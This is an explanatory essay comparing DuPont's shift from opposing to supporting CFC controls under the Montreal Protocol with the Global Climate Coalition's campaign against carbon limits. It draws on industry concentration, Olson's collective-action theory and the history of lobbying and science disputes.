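# Why fossil fuel companies organized against climate policy while CFC producers came to support ozone controls

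## What a concentrated industry is, and why it can organize

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that were once used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel the contents of aerosol cans, make plastic foam and clean electronic parts. They drift up to the stratosphere and break down ozone, the gas that shields the ground from dangerous levels of ultraviolet radiation. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas behind climate change. Governments began to restrict CFCs in the 1970s and to negotiate over greenhouse gases around 1990. In both cases, the companies that sold the products, and many of those that bought them, organized to stop or delay the limits.

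DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest CFC producer, began supporting international controls in 1986 after about a decade of resistance, and its rivals followed. By contrast, some coal, oil, gas and electricity companies and their associations set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to lobby against mandatory limits on emissions, and parts of the industry still oppose such limits. Why did large companies with similar resources use them in opposite ways? The question also applies to frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments are now debating how to regulate them.

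### The products and the treaties

General Motors developed CFCs in its laboratories in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) attributes their success in refrigeration to their being non-toxic and cheaper to make than the early alternatives. Other uses followed, and the mix varied considerably from place to place. In Western Europe in 1987, aerosol cans took half of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, and plastic foams took another third, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy. In Japan, which had a large electronics industry, cleaning accounted for nearly half of CFC shipments in 1986. The United States had banned almost all aerosol uses in 1978.

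Fossil fuels have many more uses than CFCs. They power most vehicles, heat buildings, fuel steel and cement works, and generate electricity, so power companies belong in the comparison alongside the companies that extract the fuel. According to the Transition Pathway Initiative's *Latest Carbon Performance data for electricity utilities and oil & gas companies* (2026), which draws on the International Energy Agency, the power sector produced 41% of the world's carbon dioxide from energy and industrial processes in 2024, and fossil fuels still generated over half of the world's electricity.

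Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It froze developed countries' production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, and required cuts to 80% of those levels by 1993 and 50% by 1998. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out these CFCs completely by 2000 instead.

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change followed in 1992. Its members accepted the goal of stabilizing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Industrialized countries also accepted a nonbinding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

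The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets. Industrialized countries as a group agreed to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, while developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol's method of controlling CFCs depended on how few companies made them. Most of the gas escapes during use, testing and disposal, but McDonald explains that the end-users were too dispersed to monitor, so negotiators chose to limit each country's production, consumption and trade. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which a government could calculate from the books of a few chemical companies and its own customs records.

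### How few companies

An industry is concentrated when a few companies account for most of its output. The usual measure is the concentration ratio, which is the combined output share of the largest firms, often the largest four. The largest firm's own share also matters, as the arithmetic below shows.

CFC production was concentrated by any of these measures. Maxwell and Briscoe report that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its world share was similar a decade later, when *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986) put it at 20% to 25% of output. Two firms, DuPont's subsidiary and Allied Chemicals, made all the CFCs produced in Canada, which the consultants Stevenson Kellogg Ernst & Whinney (1988) put at about 17,600 tonnes in 1987.

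To carry out the Montreal Protocol, the U.S. government gave each company an allowance based on its past production or imports. For CFC-11, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists 32.1 million kilograms for DuPont, 22.7 million for Allied-Signal, 21.7 million for Elf Atochem, the American arm of a French group, and 12.7 million for LaRoche Chemicals. These four hold about 98% of the combined allowances of the first seven companies listed, and DuPont alone holds 35%. The allowances cover imports as well as production, so they are only a proxy for output, but any plausible correction would still leave a few companies with most of the output.

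The worldwide count of CFC producers is less exact because those in the Soviet Union and China did not contribute to the industry's statistics. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, mentions thirteen producers that founded joint testing programs in 1987 and 1988, and the number had grown to seventeen by the mid-1990s. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than six major producers.

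Fossil fuel production, by contrast, is spread across many companies. The best-known figures come from Carbon Majors, a database that the think tank InfluenceMap maintains. It calculates emissions from each producer's output of coal, oil, gas or cement, and nearly nine-tenths of those emissions arise when customers burn the fuel. A company's share of emissions therefore roughly indicates its share of output, though coal counts for more than gas because it contains more carbon for the same energy. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes 4.3% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement to Saudi Aramco, the largest producer. The four largest producers account for 15.2%, the ten largest for 27.6%, and the 32 largest for just over half.

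That number is falling. It was 36 a year earlier and above 40 in every year from 2005 to 2013, according to Gilliver's (2026) Euronews report on the same data. The industry also has many smaller companies. *The 2024 Global Oil & Gas Exit List* (2024), by the German environmental group Urgewald and its partners, lists 1,769 companies that account for 95% of the world's oil and gas production, though these include pipeline and power companies as well as producers. Electricity companies do not add to the Carbon Majors shares, because the carbon dioxide from a coal-fired power station is already counted under the company that mined the coal.

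The fossil fuel industry is concentrated, but much less so than the CFC industry was. A few dozen companies out of well over a thousand supply half of the product, and none has a position close to the one DuPont had in CFCs.

State-owned companies accounted for more than half of the 2024 emissions and investor-owned companies for less than a quarter. The five largest investor-owned companies (ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips) together accounted for 5.5%. A state oil company has less need to lobby its government in the ordinary way, because the government that owns it also sends the negotiators. At the UN climate conference of November 2025, more than 80 countries proposed a roadmap away from fossil fuels, and InfluenceMap records that Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others blocked it. Although investor-owned companies have a modest share of the world's fuel, they ran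 most of the corporate campaigns in American and European politics, where they have a much larger presence.

### Why a small group finds it easier to act

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that companies with a common interest often will not act on it, and that whether they do depends in large part on the size of the group. When a campaign changes a law, every company in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing towards the campaign, so each company would like the others to pay.

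Suppose that a campaign costs 10 and is worth 100 to the industry as a whole, and that each company benefits in proportion to its share of output. A company with a 25% share gains 25, so it will pay the entire 10 even if its rivals contribute nothing, and still come out 15 ahead. A company with a 1% share gains only 1 and would lose 9 by paying alone, so it won't. A company acts alone when its share of the total benefit exceeds the cost, which in this example requires a share above 10%.

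In an industry of a hundred companies with 1% each, if each put in 0.1, the campaign would go ahead and each would be 0.9 better off. But a single contribution of 0.1 makes almost no difference to the outcome, and a company that withholds it still benefits from whatever the others achieve, so all hundred may want the same law and still fail to fund the campaign.

A handful of mid-sized companies falls between these two cases. Three firms with 4% each would gain 4 apiece, so none would pay the full 10 alone, but if they split it at 3.3 each, all three come out slightly ahead. If one pulls out, the other two would gain only 8 together for the same 10, so they will give up too. Each firm knows this, which gives it a good reason to keep its word. Three firms, unlike a hundred, can also watch one another.

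The example assumes the campaign succeeds. If it has an even chance of success, its expected worth falls to 50 and the dividing line rises to a 20% market share, so the company with a quarter of the market still pays.

DuPont's share of world capacity was close to that 25%, and its share in the United States was more than twice as high. The CFC producers' behavior fits Olson's account fairly well. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reports that eight of them, though competing fiercely to develop a replacement, agreed to share the toxicity tests on one candidate chemical, at a joint cost of $2 million to $3 million. That was a small sum for companies in a market that the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued at $2.7 billion a year, and only a few companies had to split it. The users of CFCs ranged from electronics manufacturers to small refrigerator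 repair shops, and Falkner found them too diverse to coordinate their switch to other chemicals as the producers could. His evidence concerns testing and conversion, though, and joining a lobbying effort may be easier than joining a coordinated change of production process.

With the same numbers, the argument predicts little organizing by fossil fuel companies. Saudi Aramco would gain 4.3 and would not pay 10. The three largest producers could just cover the cost together, but they are the state companies of Saudi Arabia, India and China, which are unlikely to act as a group. However, limits on carbon dioxide threaten far larger revenues than limits on CFCs did, and the cost of a lobbying campaign does not rise in proportion. If the campaign still costs 10 but the industry stands to gain 1,000, any company with a share above 1% would gain more than the whole campaign costs, and at least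 seventeen companies in the Carbon Majors database are above that level. An industry can therefore be much less concentrated than CFC production and still contain several companies with enough reason to act.

The same reasoning explains why the public often doesn't organize. A stable climate benefits billions of people a little at a time, and hardly anyone gains enough to justify paying for a campaign. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate policy to be harder than ozone policy because the costs of averting climate change would fall on a few industries while the benefits would be spread widely.

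### Lobbying and trade associations

Lobbying means trying to influence what legislators and officials decide. Companies do it by meeting them, testifying at hearings, proposing wording for bills, commissioning studies of what a rule would cost and buying advertisements to turn voters for or against the rule. Much of lobbying is supplying information, because a regulator that wants to know whether a substitute exists, or how long a factory would need to change over, usually has to ask the companies it plans to regulate.

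A trade association is a body that companies in an industry fund to speak and lobby for them together. It is a practical answer to Olson's problem because dues spread the cost among members. Olson observed that large associations tend to keep their members by offering services that outsiders cannot get, such as statistics or technical advice, and use the same dues to pay for lobbying. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the American chemical industry as a whole, did similar work on CFCs. It collected production figures from companies in several countries and ran a research program on the ozone question with the producers' money. In 1980, when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to extend its controls beyond aerosols, DuPont, a large CFC supplier, helped set up a more specialized body, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the extension. Its members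 included CFC users as well as producers, so companies that might never have organized by themselves had a group to join.

A large company can belong to a trade association and still take its own position. In the same year, DuPont broke with the Chemical Manufacturers Association and endorsed a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites.

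### Capacity without direction

Concentration helps to predict whether an industry can mount a campaign, but not which side the campaign will take. Olson's arithmetic is the same whether the 100 is profit that an industry keeps by defeating a rule or profit that it gains from one, such as a rule that takes a cheap product off the market and leaves customers to buy a more expensive one from the same suppliers. In both cases, the company with a quarter of the output gains 25 and pays for the campaign, while the company with a hundredth gains 1 and does not.

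The example also assumes that every company gains from the same outcome, which is often untrue. If a rule would raise one large producer's profits by 25 and cut another's by 25, each has reason to spend 10 opposing the other. A concentrated industry can therefore be divided over a policy, with both sides well organized.

CFC producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in 1980 to fight further controls on the chemicals. In September 1986, with DuPont still its leading producer, the same group announced its support for international limits.

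## How CFC producers moved from opposing controls to supporting them

The Alliance changed its position twelve years after scientists first suspected CFCs of harming the ozone layer. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an instrument for measuring traces of the gases, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, then argued in a 1974 paper in *Nature* that the gases would break apart in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would convert ozone to ordinary oxygen. The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so one atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

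The idea that CFCs would deplete ozone was still a prediction, and nobody had yet observed any loss. DuPont vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress in 1974 that it was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large corporations. DuPont and other chemical companies spent $3 million to $5 million on academic research into the question, and DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned of the economic cost of acting sooner, with a spokesman estimating that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

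Maxwell and Briscoe recount that DuPont officials, along with requesting a delay, pledged to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The pledge committed DuPont to little while the evidence was thin, and it did not specify who would decide which research was credible.

### The aerosol ban

Some makers of household sprays began abandoning CFCs before regulators acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax (now SC Johnson) announced that it would stop using them in its aerosols. The company recalls that an industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study. Other large consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required labels on them, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills.

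In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered an end to most uses of CFCs in aerosols. Under the timetable in EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October, spray makers had to stop using them in December, and shipments between states had to end the following April. Emissions from American aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. EPA (1993) later estimated that the ban eliminated nearly half of total US CFC consumption.

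European governments rejected an American-style ban on CFCs in sprays, so producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling to spray makers. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the ban lost DuPont and the other American producers about 20% of the world market, although the EPA's figures suggest that customers had begun to leave years earlier. The American companies now had more factory capacity than they needed. Prices stayed flat in real terms for more than ten years, and DuPont's cost-cutting did not restore its margins. DuPont therefore had good reason to oppose any further rule that bound American producers but not European ones.

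### The Alliance and the shelved substitutes

Broader US controls on CFCs seemed likely in 1980. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, and the EPA proposed to extend its controls to other uses and later ban the chemicals. DuPont and its allies formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist this proposal.

The Alliance had little need to fight controls, because public interest had faded once CFCs were out of spray cans and the new Reagan administration was reluctant to add regulation. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy also cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Falkner puts DuPont's spending on that research in the late 1970s at about $70 million, though published estimates differ widely.

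According to DuPont, its scientists reported in 1980 that several compounds were environmentally acceptable and suited to some existing uses of CFCs. The company already made one of them, CFC-22, in large quantities. Other compounds were too toxic. The main obstacle was price, because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy ordinary CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

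### The ozone hole and the court's timetable

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Researchers had expected a smaller, slower decline over many decades, based on their models. They disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible, but the discovery renewed press and public interest in ozone loss.

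The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had already sued the EPA in November 1984. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any substance it expected to damage the ozone layer in a way that could endanger public health. The NRDC argued that the EPA now had to regulate CFCs because its 1980 proposal had called CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat. The Alliance got the court's permission to join the case as a defendant.

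The EPA and the NRDC settled their lawsuit, and in May 1986 a judge approved a timetable. The agency had to propose new rules, or justify having none, by May 1987 and make a final decision by November 1987. The court later postponed both deadlines by several months.

The order left the content of the decision to the EPA, but in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, government lawyer Colson (1987) advised the State Department that a court would probably not uphold a decision to do nothing after everything officials had said about the risk. American rules might also come before any treaty. In March 1987, the first question on the U.S. Department of Commerce's list, *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), was whether enough countries would join an international agreement for it to take effect in time.

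### The shift of 1986

In June 1986, a month after the judge's order, two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence. Joe Steed was the environmental manager of the Freon division, and Mac McFarland was an atmospheric scientist. They knew from industry production figures that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had made up for lost aerosol sales, and the company expected output to keep rising by several percent a year. When they put that growth into the standard models, nearly every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

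They also had political reasons. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont worked through the Alliance to win over the companies that used CFCs, and announced its own policy change only after the Alliance had announced a similar one.

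In its position statement of September 1986, DuPont gave scientific uncertainty, previously its reason for waiting, as a reason to act. Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division, wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that the science remained very uncertain. He explained that waiting had seemed safe earlier because production was flat and scientists expected answers fairly soon. By 1986 production was back at its mid-1970s level and the answers might take decades. All the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level. At 3% a year, emissions would triple in about 37 years.

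Glas therefore supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions worldwide, and said that companies could bring substitutes to market in volume within about five years with the necessary incentives. His estimate probably mattered more to the negotiators than his endorsement. The largest producer had told them that doing without CFCs was technically possible, and Maxwell and Briscoe believe this greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out.

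### What DuPont could expect to earn

Producers saw even a freeze on CFC output as the first step towards replacing CFCs with other chemicals, because manufacturers planning new air conditioners could not rely on a coolant whose supply would never grow.

By then CFC-11 and CFC-12 were cheap bulk products that DuPont sold to large customers at heavy discounts. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, which Falkner puts at 2% of the company's revenue, and their profit margins were below average. The substitutes were harder to make and required factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the industry expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. DuPont's public estimate was two to five times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone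 Layer*.

The gap between these estimates matters because DuPont also expected to sell less. If half of the demand disappeared as customers turned to recycling or other methods, sales at five times the old price would bring in two and a half times the old revenue. At twice the old price, revenue would be unchanged, and the company would have new factories to pay for.

Customers could bear higher CFC prices because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC, a tenfold increase in the CFC price would add $18, or 3%, to its cost. Users worried more about equipment they already owned, which might become useless if supplies of the old coolant ran out.

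No producer could create a market for CFC substitutes alone, because its customers would have bought ordinary CFCs from a rival. It took a law to make them switch, and DuPont wanted that law to bind European producers too. The company supported the Montreal Protocol only after American negotiators assured it that the treaty would give its European rivals no competitive advantage.

### From a freeze to a phase-out

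DuPont's support had limits. When governments adopted the protocol in September 1987, a company spokeswoman told the *Los Angeles Times* that the required cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment." The Alliance estimated that a freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion by 2000. DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted a complete phase-out within ten. The company accepted the treaty's 50% cut as better than a stricter American rule.

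In December 1987 the EPA proposed regulations that matched the treaty. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, had earlier called for a 95% cut, but now said a 50% cut would maintain current ozone levels. The Alliance praised the proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. A lawsuit had threatened the industry with a stricter domestic rule, but it led to one the industry could accept.

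On February 22, 1988, three senators wrote to DuPont asking it to honor its old pledge to stop producing CFCs if they proved harmful. Heckert replied on March 4 that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were probably responsible. On March 24, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported, Heckert wrote to the senators again to say that DuPont would phase out production completely, though he gave no date.

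DuPont was now ahead of the regulator, at least in public. It was September before Thomas called for a total ban within ten years. Some of DuPont's customers were alarmed because they had billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs.

### The European producers

European producers were slower to support controls. In 1986 they suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty so that it could exploit a breakthrough it had made in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one high enough to allow growth. Atochem opposed the protocol until the end of the negotiations. Britain and France, where ICI and Atochem were based, held back the European Community, which took more than a year to turn the treaty into law.

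Hoechst, the largest German producer, was the first to change its position. In December 1988 a commission of the German parliament called for a 95% cut in CFCs, and Hoechst responded by supporting an eventual phase-out. The following April it set a target of 1995, as did Solvay, the only other producer in Germany. Hoechst was in a similar position to DuPont. CFCs brought in only 0.5% of its sales, and it was shifting from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialized ones. Greenpeace was also campaigning against it. Hoechst asked its government to seek the same reductions across Europe, so that its rivals would have to stop too.

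In March 1989 the European Community agreed to ban the five CFCs by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush announced the same goal for the United States a day later. When the parties met in London in June 1990, the Europeans pressed for 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. DuPont, which had broken with the European producers less than four years earlier, was now more cautious than they were and doubted that it could finish by 1997. The London amendments set the deadline at 2000.

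The amendments also suited the large producers by letting them keep control of the chemicals they were about to sell. Developing countries had wanted the right to obtain the new technology, but the parties rejected compulsory licensing and instead set up a fund to help those countries pay for the change.

### What went against DuPont

The first setback for producers was a tax on CFCs. Limits on output raise the price of a product people still need without raising the cost of making it, so the remaining producers can earn a windfall. Hembra (1989), speaking for Congress's auditors, discussed with a Senate subcommittee how the government might capture such profits, and Congress enacted the tax later that year. It started at $1.37 a pound in 1990, about twice the price of the product according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR). Under *26 USC 4681*, the government multiplies a base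 amount by a factor for each chemical's effect on ozone, and charges importers as well as domestic producers. By 1995 the base amount was $5.35. The tax took money from DuPont's CFC business but probably helped its new business in substitutes, because it narrowed the price gap between the two products.

Limits on the substitutes were a bigger threat. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group that includes the chemical once called CFC-22. HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do, but they still contain chlorine, and environmental groups wanted many of them banned. In 1990, a DuPont spokesman told Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could replace CFCs in the near term. The company had made a similar argument for CFCs in the 1970s.

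Congress nevertheless adopted an eventual ban on HCFC-22 that year. DuPont and Atochem had more success in international negotiations. In London the parties agreed only to a voluntary goal of ending HCFC use by 2040 at the latest. They adopted a binding phase-out in Copenhagen in 1992, but American producers and their customers won an exemption until 2030 for air conditioners in large buildings.

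DuPont had also expected electronics manufacturers to wait for a replacement for CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards and the most profitable part of the remaining CFC business. But in 1988 the American telephone company AT&T and a partner announced that a naturally derived cleaner could do the job, and other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that the boards didn't need cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, according to Falkner. European aerosol makers also chose hydrocarbons over HCFCs, because hydrocarbons were cheaper and harmless to ozone.

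In 1992 President Bush moved the American phase-out up to the end of 1995. Maxwell and Briscoe count this among DuPont's setbacks, which is hard to reconcile with their report that in 1991 its executives had encouraged the EPA to speed up the schedule.

### Why the same companies changed sides

DuPont fought controls in 1980 and asked for them in 1986. The industry did not become less concentrated between those years, and DuPont worked through the same trade association both times. CFC patents had expired decades earlier, so their expiry cannot explain the timing, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that it had played no part. Low margins alone do not explain the change, since CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s.

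DuPont attributes its decision to phase out CFCs to the science. In 2007 it told the House of Representatives that it had committed to the phase-out "voluntarily and unilaterally", on the basis of the Ozone Trends Panel's report and more than two years before governments did. The speed of the decision supports this explanation, as does the recollection of Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, that nobody discussed the financial effects that week.

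But the science explains DuPont's position in 1988 better than its position in 1986, when the company still described the evidence as inconclusive. Falkner points out that even in 1988 the panel's report did not require any particular policy, and that most companies that used CFCs continued to defend the treaty's 50% cut. Bedsole's recollection may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of why DuPont changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already decided in 1986 that its commercial future lay in substitutes.

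They give profit much more weight, arguing that DuPont backed controls because it expected its research to give it an advantage in a more lucrative market. The later setbacks do not refute this, because the company could not foresee them all in 1986. Its spending counts against the suspicion that it already had a substitute ready. DuPont said it had spent $15 million on the search for alternatives by September 1987, and it spent more after the treaty, with over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Falkner also doubts that the producers gained overall. He regards the treaty as a second-best outcome for companies that had fought regulation for more than ten years and then had to pay for the switch.

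The threat of American regulation best fits the timing of the shift. In 1980 DuPont could reasonably hope that resistance would prevent any new rule, and none followed. By the summer of 1986, with the ozone hole in the news and a court timetable in effect, the likely alternative to a treaty was a strict rule that applied only in the United States. American producers had learned from the aerosol ban what such a rule would cost. European producers had the same long-term interest in substitutes but faced less pressure at home, and they opposed controls for longer. The prospect of profitable substitutes probably made the treaty much easier for DuPont to accept, but it had not led the company to ask for controls before the threat of regulation returned.

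Reputation mattered more in 1988, when bills that went beyond the treaty were pending in Congress. A DuPont vice president argued that if the company hesitated, a rival would announce its withdrawal first and take the credit. DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them. But the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that when they visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

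## How the Global Climate Coalition worked against emission limits

In July 1989, sixteen months after DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, DuPont employee W. Ross Stevens III argued against limits on carbon dioxide at a hearing of the House of Representatives. He spoke for the Global Climate Coalition, which was about a month old and had not testified to Congress before. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022), a history of the coalition based on its testimony, tax filings and archives, names Stevens and his employer in a note.

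In its testimony, the coalition called the evidence of harm from climate change inconclusive and possibly exaggerated, opposed the United States acting alone, and asked for industry scientists to take part in the research. DuPont had made similar arguments about CFCs. If Stevens's appearance reflects DuPont's own view, the company had changed its position on ozone without coming to support environmental regulation in general. DuPont stood to sell substitutes for CFCs but not for coal and oil, and it had owned the oil company Conoco since 1981. But Stevens was presenting a position agreed among many companies, so his testimony is only a partial guide to DuPont's.

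### Members and money

The coalition began in June 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers, a trade association for American industry. Sixteen companies and associations met every month. The climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to Congress the previous summer had alarmed them, and the Montreal Protocol had shown that governments could agree on mandatory cuts in CFCs. According to Brulle, the founders wanted to organize early enough to prevent similar cuts for carbon dioxide.

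The coalition had 43 members by the time Stevens testified and 79 at its peak in June 1991. It became a separate organization that October, partly because the United Nations would admit only recognized nonprofit groups to its 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro. It had a board of directors, an executive committee for daily business and an operating committee that supervised the work. Seven specialized committees covered subjects such as science, economics and communications.

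Members paid dues according to their size and whether they sat on the board. In 1994 dues ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. The coalition's annual income rose from just over $400,000 that year to a peak of $1.7 million in 1997, and its recorded spending totaled $8.3 million.

That total is probably too low. The records begin in 1994 because the manufacturers' association paid the coalition's bills until then. Some of the coalition's work was also funded separately. The Global Climate Coalition's *Communications Program* (1995), a plan written for its board, sets out a fifteen-month publicity budget of $630,000. It lists the coalition as only one of seven donors. The others include the American Petroleum Institute (API), the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electricity companies, and Southern Company, a large utility.

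Companies could easily justify dues this low. If an emission limit would cost a company $10 million, $10,000 in dues would pay for itself by making the limit 0.1 percentage points less likely.

Oil and gas organizations made up only about 15% of the coalition's members on average, by Brulle's count, though accounts often describe it as an oil lobby. Electric utilities made up about 22%, as did coal, steel and railroad organizations combined. Chemical and transportation organizations made up about 12% each. The utilities were mostly interested in coal, which they burned and the railroads carried.

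The Climate Investigations Center, a watchdog group, puts coal, oil and utility interests together at 57% of the membership in *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a report based on internal documents. Brulle's three corresponding groups add up to about 59%, so the two counts seem to conflict mostly because they divide the same members differently.

Neither count measures how much power each industry had within the coalition. The API belonged from the beginning and represented all the major oil companies, but it counts as one member. Oil executives also held more of the senior positions than a 15% share would suggest. The first chairman came from Phillips Petroleum. William O'Keefe of the API took over the operating committee in 1994 and later led the whole coalition. Mobil shared the chair of the science committee with Illinois Power, a utility that relied heavily on coal. Brulle concludes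 that how control was distributed remains unknown.

### Disputing the science

The coalition closely followed the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Tracking the IPCC took about 30% of committee spending from 1994 to 1996, according to the Climate Investigations Center, and the budget for it passed $78,000 in 1996. The money paid for company scientists to attend meetings, comment on drafts and summarize the findings for members.

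In November 1995, scientists and government delegates met in Madrid to settle the physical-science part of the IPCC's second assessment. They agreed for the first time that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate." The supporting evidence was in Chapter 8, and the climate scientist Benjamin Santer was its lead author. Reviewers and delegates had asked him to make the wording clearer and to match the structure of the other chapters. Santer revised the chapter in December and removed a concluding summary that no other chapter had.

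The following spring the coalition sent journalists a memo titled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'", which accused the chapter's authors of deleting statements of doubt after governments had accepted the text. The trade journal *Energy Daily* reported the charges on May 22, 1996. On June 12 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, who alleged that the authors had corrupted peer review. Seitz had not attended the meetings, and Santer told *Physics Today* (1996) that Seitz never contacted him or the other lead authors before writing.

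Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, checked the accusation against the panel's rules. Stephen Schneider was not neutral, since he had attended some of the meetings and signed Santer's public reply. But he and Paul Edwards conceded that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its formal acceptance, so the coalition's reading of them was not completely implausible. However, the US government's official review had asked that the authors modify the chapter after Madrid, and none of the 96 countries represented there supported the complaint. The journal *Nature* judged the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, though it thought the revisions might have subtly favored the report's conclusions. The coalition had found a gap in the panel's procedures but had no good evidence of fraud.

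Santer spent most of that summer answering the charges instead of doing research. The attack did little to slow the negotiations, and a former IPCC official told Brulle that the coalition's effort had been "totally ineffective." In Geneva that July, governments endorsed the assessment, and the American delegation announced that it would now support a binding target.

The coalition's science committee described the evidence more carefully. In December 1995 its co-chairman Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, drafted an introduction to climate science for the coalition. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, an archive's summary of the document, quotes his view that the basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions were "well established and cannot be denied." Bernstein also reviewed the theories of scientists who rejected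 the mainstream explanation, such as Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, and found those theories unconvincing. The coalition's bulletin cited both men that month. Members cut Bernstein's criticism of the theories before the coalition released the document.

Brulle says the draft treats human-driven climate change as an established fact, but the quoted sentence refers only to a "potential" impact. The *New York Times* went further in 2009, reporting that the coalition had publicly disputed what its own advisers accepted, and had to publish a correction a week later. According to SEJournal, the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists, the coalition acknowledged in a later version of its public briefing paper a consensus that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming, and said the disagreement was over how much and how fast. The coalition distributed that version in 1998,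 and it may have existed in some form by 1995.

The coalition could therefore claim, with some support from its own scientists, that large uncertainties remained. Its *Climate Models Issues and Challenges* (1997) took this position, advising policymakers that computer projections were not yet reliable enough to use. But the coalition cannot easily defend promoting researchers whose arguments its own expert had rejected and then leaving out his reasons.

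### Counting the costs

The coalition published its first economic study within weeks of its founding. In it, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that a 20% cut in carbon emissions by 2000 would raise electricity costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Members of Congress had proposed a cut of that size. Over the next decade, the coalition hired several economic consulting firms to produce more estimates.

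These studies provided cost estimates that reporters could quote. In a letter to journalists about one of the studies, the Global Climate Coalition (1994) predicted energy taxes of $900 per household and losses of $500 billion to the American economy by 2000, and said the policies offered "no guaranteed benefit."

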